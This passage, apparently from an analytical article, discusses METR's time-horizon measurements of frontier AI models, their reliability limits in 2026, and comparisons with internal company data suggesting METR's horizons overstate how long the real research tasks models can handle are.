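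METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that an exponential fits the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowing. But as METR also says, the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the lack of slowing so far can't rule one out.

### Longer tasks and real work

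In May 2026, METR added a notice to the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update, reports METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and given without intervals.

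The update also included tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The result supports the objection in Witkin's *Against the METR graph* that automatically scored tasks that don't involve other people or scarce resources are unlike real work.

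In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's horizons with data from inside two AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's data give values 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. The company data measure a different quantity, because company tasks are less clearly specified and the people who do them know the work well. METR's horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long a task a company can hand over to a model, but the gap doesn't show that METR misjudged its own tasks.

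Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the trend on METR's tasks won't carry over to real research either. However, a few months of data from one company is weak evidence against a trend measured over several years.
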